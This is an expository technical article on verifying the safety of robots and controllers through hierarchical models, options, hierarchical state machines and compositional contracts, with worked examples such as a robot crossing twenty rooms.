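# Hierarchical and temporally abstracted models for safety verification

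## What a layered model is and why direct verification runs out

A layered, or hierarchical, model describes one system at two or more levels of detail. The lowest level is a detailed model that records every small action and every time step. The level above is a smaller model in which one state stands for many detailed states and one step stands for a longer stretch of behaviour, such as crossing a room or running a subroutine. Safety verification tries to prove, rather than just test, that a system stays out of dangerous states. Engineers use layers when the detailed model is too big, or the run too long, for a direct proof. The approach draws on formal verification for proof methods and on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, for ways to model long actions.

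### Models, policies and safety properties

The usual detailed model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that still matters, such as motor wear. A policy, which some authors call a strategy or a scheduler, is the rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so every event has a definite probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4.

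The simplest safety property is an invariant, which requires that the system never enter an unsafe state. A robot can usually satisfy this by never leaving its charger, so a useful specification also requires progress. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a target without first touching an unsafe state. On the six-cell grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask for its maximum over all policies, with one cell as the goal and another as the hazard. The maximum is what the best controller could achieve. The minimum over all policies is a lower bound that holds whatever the controller does, so it is the number to use when an adversary, a human operator or unexamined software makes the choices.

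Model checking computes such numbers by going through the whole model. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the workflow of Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker. The tool expands a short description of the system into an explicit set of states and transitions, then solves a system of equations over those states. For the best reach-avoid probability within k steps, the equation for a state s is

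V_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all successor states s′. V is always 1 on target states and 0 on unsafe ones, and V_0 is 0 everywhere else. Suppose the goal lies one cell east of the robot and "east" is the only action. One sweep gives 0.6, a second gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a third gives 0.936. This procedure, value iteration, needs as many sweeps as the property has steps. Where the property has no step limit, the tool keeps sweeping until the values change by less than a set tolerance.

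The answer covers every state and path of the model, including those that no test campaign would reach. But it is only about the model, so a wrong transition probability can make it wrong about the machine.

### The number of states

A state assigns a value to each variable, so the number of possible states is the product of the numbers of values the variables can take. Volk and colleagues work with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the MDP has 90 states. The MDP for the real game, which has four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it is exponential in the number of variables and parallel components, as Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) note in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large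 MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*.

For most tools, memory limits how large a model they can check. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared file format from developers of the main tools, reports that probabilistic model checkers now very often list every state, transition and probability explicitly. Hartmanns and Hermanns measured how much memory such a list takes on a machine with 8 GB. A network protocol with 12.1 million states took 2.6 GB, another with 37.4 million took 7.3 GB, and one with 84.9 million did not fit. That is roughly 200 bytes a state. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts the efficient range of mature tools at about 10⁷ states. Adding memory helps only to a limited extent, because a server with 200 GB holds a billion states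 at 200 bytes each, and a single extra variable with 100 values brings a ten-million-state model to that size.

The limit of 10⁷ to 10⁸ states applies only to explicit storage in ordinary memory. Hartmanns and Hermanns checked 3.5 billion states in under eight hours by keeping the model on disk and loading one part at a time. Symbolic methods store the model as a decision diagram, a compressed graph that shares repeated structure, instead of listing every state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled models of more than 10¹⁰ states this way.

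Compression depends on regularity, though. In Hartmanns and Hermanns's comparison, a fully symbolic engine needed only 0.4 GB for a consensus protocol with 195 million states, but exceeded the 12-hour limit on a wireless protocol with 1.2 billion. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) attributes part of the problem to the probabilities, because a plain binary encoding of numeric values does not usually give a compact diagram. Symbolic compression would probably work poorly for a model of a robot whose chance of slipping differs from one floor tile to the next.

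### The length of the run

The horizon is the number of steps over which a property must hold, and small risks compound over those steps. If a system gets through each step safely with probability 0.999, given that it has been safe so far, it stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.90 and for 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. A designer who wants a 0.99 probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps has to show that the probability of failure at each step is at most about 1 in 100,000.

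No choice of model changes this probability. If we group the 1,000 steps into 20 stretches of 50, each stretch is safe with probability 0.951, and the probability that all 20 are safe is still 0.37. A shorter chain can, however, reduce the amount of computation and the build-up of error in the analysis.

The work grows with the time limit because a limit of k steps requires k sweeps over the states. In models with real-time clocks, the number of states can grow too, since the checker may have to add a clock to the state to test a deadline. When Hartmanns and Hermanns raised the time limit on a file-server model from 100 units to 800, the model grew from 18 million states to 181 million.

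The game Orchard shows how error builds up. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. Volk and colleagues allowed the probability of each face to lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36. Over a game of 21 or 22 rounds, that small uncertainty makes the probability of winning range from 0.43, with the least favourable die the intervals permit, to 0.80. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that models of longer behaviours help because a planner covers the same horizon in fewer applications of the model and so accumulates less error. That is right only if someone establishes the probabilities of the long step accurately in their own right, because a 50-step behaviour built from 50 uncertain one-step probabilities can carry all 50 errors.

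### Options, blocks and the high-level model

A long step must be defined as exactly as a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard definition in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and called such a step an option. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, their robot has an option for docking with its battery charger, which may start wherever the charger is in sight and stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Klissarov and colleagues liken such behaviours to the functions and subroutines of a programming language.

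Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. This is because where an option ends and how long it takes depend only on the option and the state in which it began. Each option therefore has a well-defined table of outcomes, which a planner can use wherever it would have used one-step probabilities.

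They tried this on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each move goes the wrong way a third of the time. Each room had two options, one for each hallway leading out. Value iteration with single moves spread correct values outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, whereas with the hallway options every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, a planner with only the hallway options could not solve the task, because those options take the robot only to hallways.

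Blocks divide up the states, whereas options divide up time. A block is a set of detailed states that the analyst treats as one unit, such as a room or a subroutine. The system enters a block through its entry states and leaves through its exit states. A block that the analyst studies as a separate model is called a sub-MDP. In *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, Junges and Spaan (2022) build a layered model by partitioning an MDP into blocks, analysing the blocks, and using the results to build a small MDP, the high-level model, whose states stand for whole blocks. Many blocks are nearly identical, so Junges and Spaan describe them with one template whose probabilities depend on a parameter. Their suggested applications include the inspection of several rooms on a floor and a robot whose components slowly degrade.

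### Merging states and merging time

State abstraction merges several detailed states into one, so the model no longer distinguishes between them. Temporal abstraction leaves the states as they are and skips the moments between decisions. Layered models usually do both, but the two affect a proof quite differently.

McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998) stress in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* that options on their own merge only time. Their example is a reconnaissance plane that has to observe several sites and get home before its fuel runs out. Described in tiny movements, the problem has billions of state-action combinations. With options that each fly the plane to one site, the planner makes decisions only at the sites, which leaves 874,800 elements, few enough for an exact solution. The plane still passes through all the positions in between, but the planner has nothing to decide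 there.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that if the tables of outcomes are correct, a plan over options achieves exactly the value that the planner computed for it. Planning methods that merge states generally lack this guarantee, even when their models are correct. The value may not be the best possible. In one of their navigation tasks, the best plan over seven landmark options took 600 steps, while single moves could do it in 425. For a safety proof, an accurate value matters more than the lost efficiency. A proof can directly use a correct table for "cross the room from this exact spot", whereas a table for "cross the room from somewhere near the door" may be an average over many spots, some much worse than others.

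### A robot crossing twenty rooms

Suppose a robot has to cross 20 rooms in a row without hitting anything. Each room has 5,000 local states (for example, 625 floor tiles times eight headings), and crossing it takes at most 50 steps. A wear variable with 100 levels describes the condition of the robot's wheels. More wear makes a slip more likely, and wear changes only between rooms.

| | Flat model | Layered model |
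|---|---|---|
| States | 20 × 5,000 × 100 = 10⁷ | 20 × 100 = 2,000 high-level states, plus one room template of 5,000 |
| Horizon | 20 × 50 = 1,000 steps | 20 decisions, with at most 50 steps inside the template for each |
| State updates to check one way of crossing | 10⁷ × 1,000 = 10¹⁰ | about 2.5 × 10⁷ |

Nearly all the work in the right-hand column goes into the template, which needs 50 sweeps over 5,000 states for each of 100 levels of wear. The 20 sweeps over the high-level model add only 40,000 updates. The comparison slightly overstates the layered model's advantage, because a flat checker that exploited the order of the rooms could work backwards from the last one and need only 5 × 10⁸ updates. The remaining factor of 20 comes from reusing one template for every room, and it disappears if each room has its own layout.

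At 200 bytes a state, the flat model needs about 2 GB, so a present-day tool could still check it directly, though it is close to the limit. Adding a second wear variable for the brakes, also with 100 levels, gives the flat model 10⁹ states. The layered model then has 200,000 high-level states and the same 5,000-state template, now with two parameters.

A high-level state such as "room 7, wear 42" means that the robot is at the entrance to room 7 with wear level 42. The template provides a contract for each crossing, which specifies how reliably and quickly the robot gets from the entrance to the exit. The high-level calculation chains these contracts. For a 0.99 chance of a safe run, each crossing can fail at most about once in 2,000 attempts.

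The high-level model's accuracy depends partly on what "at the entrance" means. If the doorway is a single detailed state, then "room 7, wear 42" describes one exact situation and the model merges only time steps. If the doorway is three tiles wide and the robot can arrive at several headings, the same label covers many situations. Suppose a crossing is safe with probability 0.999 from the middle of the doorway and 0.98 from its edge. A high-level model that uses the average, 0.9895, predicts a safe run with probability 0.81. But a robot that leaves one room close to the wall may well enter the next one close to the wall, and if it does so every time, the true probability is 0.67. Using 0.98 throughout would be sound, meaning that a "safe" verdict is never wrong about the detailed model, but it would underestimate the safety of a robot that keeps to the middle. The two models would also stop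 matching if wear increased inside a room or a crossing took more than 50 steps. What must be true of the rooms for a proof about the 2,000 states to hold for the 10⁷?

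## Deciding where to divide the states and the time

Whether a proof about the rooms carries over to the full model depends first on whether the rooms are good units. An analyst could divide the building into rooms or into long strips that each run through several rooms. Both give a smaller model, but the strips would be nearly useless because the robot could cross between them at hundreds of places.

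### Narrow boundaries, repeated blocks and weak influence

The most useful blocks have few entry and exit states. In the twenty-room example, a doorway three tiles wide that the robot can cross at any of eight headings has 24 entry states. A high-level model that distinguishes them has 20 × 100 × 24 = 48,000 states instead of 2,000. This is still about 200 times fewer than the flat model's 10⁷, which is the ratio of a room's 5,000 local states to its 24 entry states. The table of outcomes grows faster, because it has a probability for every pair of entry and exit states, or 24 × 24 = 576 for each level of wear. If the robot could enter a room at any of its 5,000 local states, the high-level model would be as large as the flat one.

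Repeated blocks, such as identical rooms that share one template, save data as well as computation. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that simultaneously learns how to cross rooms and how to choose between crossings. If all rooms share the same dynamics, the paper's bound on the number of practice episodes does not depend on the number of rooms.

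Blocks can also divide time instead of the state space. *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides a long run into time blocks of equal length and treats the state at each block boundary as the exit state. It assumes the blocks are equivalent, so a single sub-MDP describes them all.

Finally, what happens inside one block should have little effect on what happens inside another. Suppose the robot can pick up one of ten loads in room 3, and the load changes how it steers in room 4. The entry state then has to include the load, so the 24 entries become 240. A variable that changes inside a room but makes no difference later can stay out of the high-level model. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) reach a similar rule for programs made of subroutines in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*. When a subroutine can end in several ways, the planner needs to compare the endings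 only on variables that the subroutine can change and that affect the calling routine's later reward.

### What nesting saves in a state machine

Researchers have worked out the exact value of these properties for hierarchical state machines, a simpler kind of model without probabilities. Such a machine is a collection of modules made up of ordinary nodes and boxes, and each box stands for a complete copy of a lower module, with its own entry and exit nodes. Alur and Yannakakis use a digital clock as an example in *Model checking of hierarchical state machines*. The top module has 24 boxes for the hours, each hour has 60 boxes for the minutes, and each minute has 60 nodes for the seconds. The description needs 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 vertices because all the hours share one module, as do all the minutes. Replacing every box with its contents gives a flat machine with 86,400 vertices.

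Flattening a hierarchical model can increase its size exponentially with the depth of nesting. If a machine has 30 levels above its bottom module and each level calls the next one twice, the flat version contains 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, copies of the bottom module. The hierarchical description has only 31 modules.

A checker can often work directly on the small description. To check whether the system can reach an unsafe node, it searches from the top module's entry. The first time it reaches a box for a given module, it searches that module and records which exits are reachable. At later boxes for the same module, it looks up the recorded exits and continues from there. It therefore searches each module only once, however many copies the flat machine contains.

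If a module has several entries, the checker has to repeat the search for each one, because different entries may lead to different exits. Alur's *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* gives the complexity of checking three kinds of property. Reachability covers invariants such as "never enter an unsafe state". Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, for example "after every alarm the robot eventually stops". Computation tree logic (CTL) also describes which continuations are available, for example "from every reachable state, some path leads back to the charger". In the table, M is the size of the flat machine, K the size of the hierarchical one, k the largest number of entries to a module, d the largest number of exits, and f the length of the formula. The bounds omit constant factors.

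| Property | Flat machine | Hierarchical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | M | K · k² |
| LTL | M · 2^f | K · k² · 8^f |
| CTL | M · f | K · k² · 2^(f·d) |

For reachability, many entries to a module are harmless if it has few exits, because the checker can search backwards from the exits. In *Analysis of Recursive State Machines*, Alur, Benedikt and colleagues therefore replace k with a smaller number. They take the number of entries or exits for each module, whichever is lower, and use the largest of these values.

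For CTL, every additional exit adds a lot of computation. With a formula of length 4, the last factor is 16 for modules with one exit and about a million for modules with five. It grows this quickly because the truth of a CTL formula at an exit can depend on what follows the box. Alur and Yannakakis describe a machine that tries to send a message, tries again if the first attempt fails, and then aborts. Both attempts use the same module. The formula "the next state can be an abort" is false at the failure exit of the first attempt and true at the failure exit of the second, so the checker needs two versions of the module. With two exits it may need four, because the formula can hold at both exits, only the first, only the second, or neither.

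These savings depend on modules running one at a time. Alur shows that analysing two hierarchical machines that run in parallel and synchronise on shared events requires, in general, expanding them into flat machines. The reachability problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. The problem is harder still if parallel machines can synchronise at any depth of the hierarchy. Alur's survey mentions that less computation is needed if they may synchronise only at the top level. Two robots would meet this restriction if they handed over parcels only in the corridor, but not if they could bump into each other anywhere inside a room.

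The savings also require that a node have the same safety status in every copy of its module. If an arm position is dangerous only in room 7, the analyst must give room 7 its own module.

### Why the way in matters

The checker in these algorithms treats each entry of a module separately. Merging the entries causes the same error as averaging over the wide doorway, and the error can be large. Suppose a room has two doors, and the robot crosses safely with probability 1.0 if it enters by the first and 0.8 if it enters by the second. A high-level model with one state for "in the room" and the average probability, 0.9, predicts that the robot will safely cross three such rooms in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. But a plan that always uses the second door succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.

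A planner could easily choose that plan, because the two doors are identical in the high-level model and the second may lie on a slightly shorter route.

The underlying problem is that the merged model is not Markov, meaning its current state and action do not determine the probabilities of what comes next. Consider a robot that picks one of the doors at random and then uses the same kind of door in every room. It crosses the first room with probability 0.90. If it succeeds, it is more likely to be using the good door, so its probability of crossing the second room is 0.91. After another success, its probability of crossing the third is 0.92. A single fixed probability for "in the room" cannot reproduce these numbers. Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with options forms a semi-Markov process, but their result does not help here because it requires the planner to know the exact detailed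 state in which each option begins.

An analyst can remove the error by giving each door its own high-level state. This is practical with two doors, but much less so with hundreds of entry states, or with continuous positions, where the number of entries is infinite.

### Realizable Abstractions

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) takes a middle course. The transition probabilities of its high-level model depend on the current block, the previous block and the high-level action, which makes the model a second-order MDP. The probabilities for a room can then differ depending on whether the robot entered from the west or the east. This separates the two doors of the example if they lead from different rooms, but the model still merges them if both lead from the same room.

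The guarantees concern value, the expected sum of rewards when a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. For each combination of previous block, current block and high-level action, the high-level model implies two kinds of number:

- Ṽ, the discounted reward that the agent collects before it leaves the current block
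- h̃(b′), the discounted probability that b′ is the next block, in which an arrival after t steps is again multiplied by γ^t

An option that starts when the agent enters the block and stops when it leaves has true counterparts of these numbers in the detailed model, V(s) and h(b′ | s), which depend on the exact entry state s. The combination is (α, β)-realizable if a single option satisfies

(1 − γ)(Ṽ − V(s)) ≤ α  and  h̃(b′) − h(b′ | s) ≤ β

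for every other block b′ and every state s through which the agent can enter from the previous block. The high-level model as a whole is realizable if every combination is. Roughly, the detailed system must be able to do at least as well as the high-level model indicates, within the tolerances α and β, from every possible entry.

Some ways of dividing the states cannot meet this requirement with useful values in the high-level model. Cipollone and colleagues give an example of a grid with one entry state 11 steps from the exit and another 21 steps away. With γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching the exit are 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 and 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34. If the high-level model assigns 0.6 and the allowed shortfall β is 0.09, the near entry is within the limit, but the far one falls short by 0.26. (The formal definition also multiplies these quantities by 1 − γ, which is omitted here.) The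 only remedies are to lower the 0.6, which would understate the probability from the near entry, or to divide the states differently.

When the model is realizable, an analyst can find an option for each block separately and join the options together. The main theorem limits how far the true value of the combined policy can fall below the high-level value:

high-level value − true value ≤ α / (1 − γ)² + β·N / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

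Here N is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the discount factor of the high-level model. The bound does not depend on the number of detailed states, so it applies even when that number is infinite. But it is loose. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and 20 blocks, the second term is two million times β, while the largest possible value is 100. For this term to be at most 1, β has to be at most 5 in ten million.

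The theorem does not guarantee a good policy, because a high-level model full of zeros is trivially realizable. For near-optimality, the model must also be admissible, which means that for every option in the detailed model, some high-level action has numbers at least as high. If the model is both realizable and admissible, the best high-level policy leads to a detailed policy whose value is within the same bound of the true optimum. Verifying a fixed policy requires only realizability, which prevents the high-level model from overestimating what the policy can achieve.

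#### When the horizon gets shorter

A planner's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a layered model shortens it only if γ̄ is smaller than γ. Cipollone and colleagues prove that in an admissible model, γ̄ must be at least γⁿ, where n is the fewest steps in which the agent can leave a block. With γ = 0.99 and a fastest exit of 50 steps, γ̄ could be as low as 0.61, which would reduce the effective horizon from 100 steps to between two and three. If the fastest exit takes one step, γ̄ cannot be smaller than γ and the horizon does not shrink.

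Taken literally, this excludes an ordinary room with a two-way door, because a robot on the threshold can step straight back out. A designer could avoid the problem by forbidding that move.

Rewards must also be sparse. If the agent can collect the maximum reward at every step inside a block, γ̄ again has to equal γ. Jonsson and colleagues' bounds on the number of practice episodes also depend on how sparse rewards are. For 20 rooms and 20 high-level decisions, their formulas give a bound about 20 times lower than the corresponding flat algorithm's when the only reward is for reaching a goal, but about 20 times higher when rewards can occur at any step. A reach-avoid property meets the sparsity condition because the only reward it needs is a 1 at the target.

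#### Value is not safety

Delay and failure both lower an option's discounted value. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, an option that always gets there in 20 steps has value 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. An option that gets there in 10 steps with probability 0.6 and otherwise crashes has value 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰, also about 0.36. A guarantee about value therefore does not distinguish the two, although the second crashes 40% of the time.

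A value guarantee gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely, because discounting never increases that probability. This bound is loose over long runs. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to arrive safely after 100 steps has a value of only 0.37.

Making "unsafe" a separate block does not solve the problem either. The second condition in the definition limits only how far the true probability of reaching a block can fall below the high-level model's estimate. If the high-level model gives the unsafe block probability 0, every option meets the condition for that block, including one that crashes often. For a safety proof, the analyst would have to add an upper limit on the probability of entering the unsafe block, and would probably want to drop the discount. Even then, the result would cover only the options chosen to carry out the plan, not everything else the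 robot could do in the same rooms.

#### Learning the options with RARL

Cipollone and colleagues also present a learning algorithm, RARL, which starts from a given division, a high-level model and a simulator of the detailed system. It plans in the high-level model and follows the plan until it reaches a block for which it has no option yet. It then trains an option for that block, maximising the reward inside the block while reaching each neighbouring block with at least the required discounted probability. If the trained option collects much less reward than estimated in the high-level model, RARL lowers the reward in that model and plans again.

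With high probability, the policy is near-optimal in all but a limited number of episodes. This number is proportional to the amount of training one option needs times the number of block-action combinations, and it falls if blocks of the same kind share their options. RARL corrects only the rewards. It assumes the transition probabilities are realizable from the start, and it never changes the division.

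It also weakens the definition by requiring each option to meet its constraints only on average over the entry states that the robot currently tends to use, rather than from every one of them. This matters for proofs because the bound on episodes then depends on assuming that old options stay good enough when new ones change where the robot enters. The same difficulty arises with trained controllers.

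### Where a division comes from

Methods such as RARL need to be given the division, usually by an engineer who knows the system. An engineer can also change the system to make the proof easier. For instance, making the robot stop at a marked spot before it enters each room could reduce 24 entry states to one. The steps an engineer chooses are also easy to inspect. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow and correct a robot's plan when its steps are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which is hardly possible when the steps are forces at the joints. But an engineer's division can leave out behaviour that matters. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

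For software, much of the division is already in the code. Alur and colleagues treat each procedure as a block whose entries correspond to the arguments of a call and whose exits correspond to the returned values. The programming language also determines which variables each procedure can read or change, so a checker can discard local variables when the procedure ends. Alur describes experiments that compute a single large step from a module's entries to its exits once, then reuse that step wherever the module appears. Code is the most dependable source of boundaries because the program defines them and nobody has to guess. Dividing by procedure works poorly when procedures share a lot of data, since 20 global true-or-false variables can multiply the number of states by about a million. It does not apply to a neural network that controls a robot directly, because such a network has no procedures.

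The remaining possibility is option discovery, in which an algorithm constructs the options. Klissarov and colleagues group the methods by whether they learn from the agent's own experience, stored datasets, or foundation models such as large language models. Discovery is hard because the algorithm has to choose a starting set, a policy and a stopping rule for every option, and the options have to work together. Most methods simplify the problem, for example by giving each option its own objective or letting every option start anywhere.

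Option discovery is attractive when nobody knows the structure in advance, but it can take more data and computation than solving the original problem without a hierarchy, so it makes sense mainly if the agent will reuse the options in many tasks. Researchers usually want options that help an agent explore, learn faster or transfer skills. These goals don't require the narrow boundaries or similar outcomes from every entry state that make verification easier. An option that can start anywhere is convenient for learning but about the worst case for a proof. Methods that look for bottlenecks, the few states that connect densely linked regions, probably come closest to what verification needs, because a bottleneck is much like a narrow doorway.

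Klissarov and colleagues concede that it is still unclear what makes a structure good for learning. For verification, a bad division is easier to recognise, and most of the signs can be checked before attempting a proof. The clearest is a wide spread of outcomes within one block. If the same option succeeds with probability 1.0 from one entry and 0.8 from another, the analyst needs to split the block or control more tightly how the robot enters it. Another sign is a high-level model that keeps growing as the analyst adds variables to make it accurate, until it is nearly as large as the flat one. A division also saves little time if the robot can leave its blocks after a step or two, and little work if each block needs its own template. With a bad division, a learning agent may learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy than an agent without a hierarchy. This last sign is ambiguous, because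 the best hierarchical policy usually differs from the best flat one, as Jonsson and colleagues note, even when the division suits a proof.

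## Stating and establishing what each low-level behaviour guarantees

Once an analyst has divided a system into blocks, the high-level model needs numbers that describe what happens inside each block. For the twenty-room robot, these numbers describe how reliably an option gets the robot from a room's entrance to its exit. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to record this, but it was designed for planning and leaves out information that a safety proof needs.

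### The standard model of an option

The standard description is the multi-time model, which Precup and Sutton, in *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, named for the fact that an option can end at many different times. In the usual form, which Sutton and colleagues give, the model of an option o that starts in state s has two parts. One part is the discounted reward that the agent can expect along the way:

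r_o(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k]

Here k is the number of steps until the option stops, which can vary from run to run. The other part has a number for every state s′ in which the option might stop:

p_o(s, s′) = Σ over k ≥ 1 of γ^k · P(o stops in s′ after exactly k steps)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the option takes the robot to the east doorway in two or three steps, with equal probability. The number for the east doorway is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.77, although the robot always gets there.

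This is convenient for planning because the value of running the option and then continuing is r_o(s) + Σ p_o(s, s′) V(s′), which has the same form as the value of a single action. The models can also be chained. As Precup, Sutton and Singh, in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*, proved, the model of "first a, then b" follows from the separate models of a and b:

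p_ab(s, s″) = Σ over s′ of p_a(s, s′) · p_b(s′, s″)

The planner never has to store how long each option takes, because the discount already accounts for it.

Precup and colleagues also proved that accurate models are "non-overpromising", meaning that r_o(s) + Σ p_o(s, s′) V*(s′) is never more than V*(s), the best value that any policy can achieve from s. This condition compares the model with the best available policy, not with the option itself, so it is not a safety guarantee, although it resembles one. A model can meet it even if it gives a high probability of success to an option that fails half the time, as long as some other policy would do as well as the model predicts.

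### What the discounted numbers hide

Consider three options for crossing a room, again with γ = 0.9.

| Option | What the robot does | Number for the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Always reaches the exit after 12 steps | 0.9¹² = 0.28 |
| Hasty | Reaches the exit after 6 steps with probability 0.53, otherwise falls down a stairwell | 0.53 × 0.9⁶ = 0.28 |
| Through the forklift lane | Always reaches the exit after 12 steps, but drives across a forbidden lane on the way | 0.9¹² = 0.28 |

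The careful and hasty options have the same number, so the outcome part of the model, like discounted value, does not separate lateness from failure. If the hasty option stops at the bottom of the stairwell, the model also has a number for that state, but discounting shrinks it too. For an option certain to fall after 30 steps, that number would be only 0.04.

The option through the forklift lane has a different problem, because the model records where an option stops but not what happens on the way. In Precup and Sutton's example of moving between rooms, each option has only two kinds of outcome, in which the robot either reaches the intended hallway or leaves through the other one. A designer could add a penalty for entering the lane, which would appear in the reward part of the model. But the reward is an average, so a small penalty incurred every time can look the same as a large one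 incurred rarely.

Two changes remove these problems. Setting γ to 1 makes p_o(s, s′) an ordinary probability, and ending the option as soon as it touches an unsafe state ensures that every violation appears as an outcome. The value of p_o for the exit is then a reach-avoid probability. However, it applies only to one exact starting state and does not limit how long the crossing takes.

### Contracts

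A contract supplies the missing parts. It consists of an entry set I, an exit set F, a deadline of T steps, an unsafe set U and a probability p. The option satisfies the contract if, for every state s in I,

P_s(reach F within T steps without first touching U) ≥ p

For one of the twenty rooms, the set I could contain the 24 entry states of the west doorway at a given level of wear, and F the corresponding states of the east doorway. U could contain every state in which the robot touches an obstacle, with T = 50 steps and p = 0.995. The contract applies to each of the 24 entry states, including the worst, and not only on average. With a 50-step deadline for each room, the twenty contracts together allow at most 1,000 steps for the whole run.

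To chain two contracts, the analyst has to show that every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. A larger entry set makes a contract easier to connect to the one before it but harder to satisfy, because the option has to work from more states. A larger exit set is easier to reach but may include states outside the next contract's entry set.

The idea of stating what each behaviour guarantees comes from program verification. In Hoare logic, a classical method for proving programs correct, each piece of a program has a precondition and a postcondition, and the proof connects them. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a small racing car, with one neural network controller for each type of track segment. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement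 Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) extends contracts to teams of learning agents.

### From contracts to a high-level model

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework that builds a high-level model directly from such contracts. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) adds a full proof and extends the framework to agents that cannot observe the whole state. A "subsystem" in this framework is an option with an entry set, an exit set, a deadline and a learned policy.

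A collection of subsystems is composable if, for any two of them, the exit set of one either lies completely inside the entry set of the other or does not overlap it. The same next subsystems are then available wherever a subsystem finishes within its exit set. Each high-level state can then be defined as the group of detailed states in which the same subsystems can start.

The high-level model is a parametric MDP, in which some probabilities are symbols whose values the analyst fills in later. Each subsystem c has one such symbol, p_c. If the plan runs c, the model moves to the next high-level state with probability p_c and to a permanent failure state with probability 1 − p_c. For the twenty rooms in a row, this gives a chain of twenty steps, each with a branch to failure.

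The main theorem relates this small model to the detailed system. If every subsystem c succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, then for any high-level plan

true probability of reaching the target ≥ probability predicted by the high-level model

The proof works through the plan one subsystem at a time. Suppose every contract has p = 0.995. The robot crosses the first room with probability at least 0.995 and ends up somewhere in the doorway, but we don't know how likely each position is. Its chance of then crossing the second room is a weighted average of its chances from each position. Each of those chances is at least 0.995, so the average is too, whatever the weights are. The probability of crossing both rooms is therefore at least 0.995². Repeating this step covers any route to the target. If the plan allows several routes, their probabilities add up,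 because each detailed run follows only one route.

This solves the earlier problem of the room with two doors. The contract has to use the worse door's 0.8, so no choice of doors can do worse than the prediction.

The theorem depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The robot has to stop each option when it reaches the exit. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism detects this, which is a real assumption for a robot that sees only camera images.
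- If a policy uses memory, the memory has to start fresh in each room. Otherwise its success could depend on what happened earlier, and the entry state would not determine it.
- The definition of a subsystem contains no unsafe set. In their examples the task fails as soon as the agent touches lava, so reaching the exit implies that it avoided the lava. If an agent could touch something dangerous and carry on, the theorem would guarantee only that it arrived.

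The theorem also works in only one direction, because a low prediction from the high-level model does not show that the system is unsafe. The model treats a robot that misses a deadline by one step or leaves by the wrong door as having failed permanently, even though the robot may still reach the target. Simulation relations, covered in the next section, extend this kind of argument to models with more than one useful outcome per option.

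### Splitting a requirement between the options

An engineer usually starts with a requirement for the whole system, such as a 0.95 probability of success, and needs to know what to demand of each option. Neary and colleagues look for the smallest total of the p_c for which some high-level plan reaches the goal with probability 0.95.

The calculation uses a second set of unknowns, x(s, c), the expected number of times the plan runs subsystem c from high-level state s. For each state, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the start as one arrival. The expected number of arrivals at the goal must be at least 0.95. Because these constraints multiply x by p_c, the problem is bilinear, which makes it harder to solve than a linear program. Neary and colleagues use a commercial solver that finds the global optimum.

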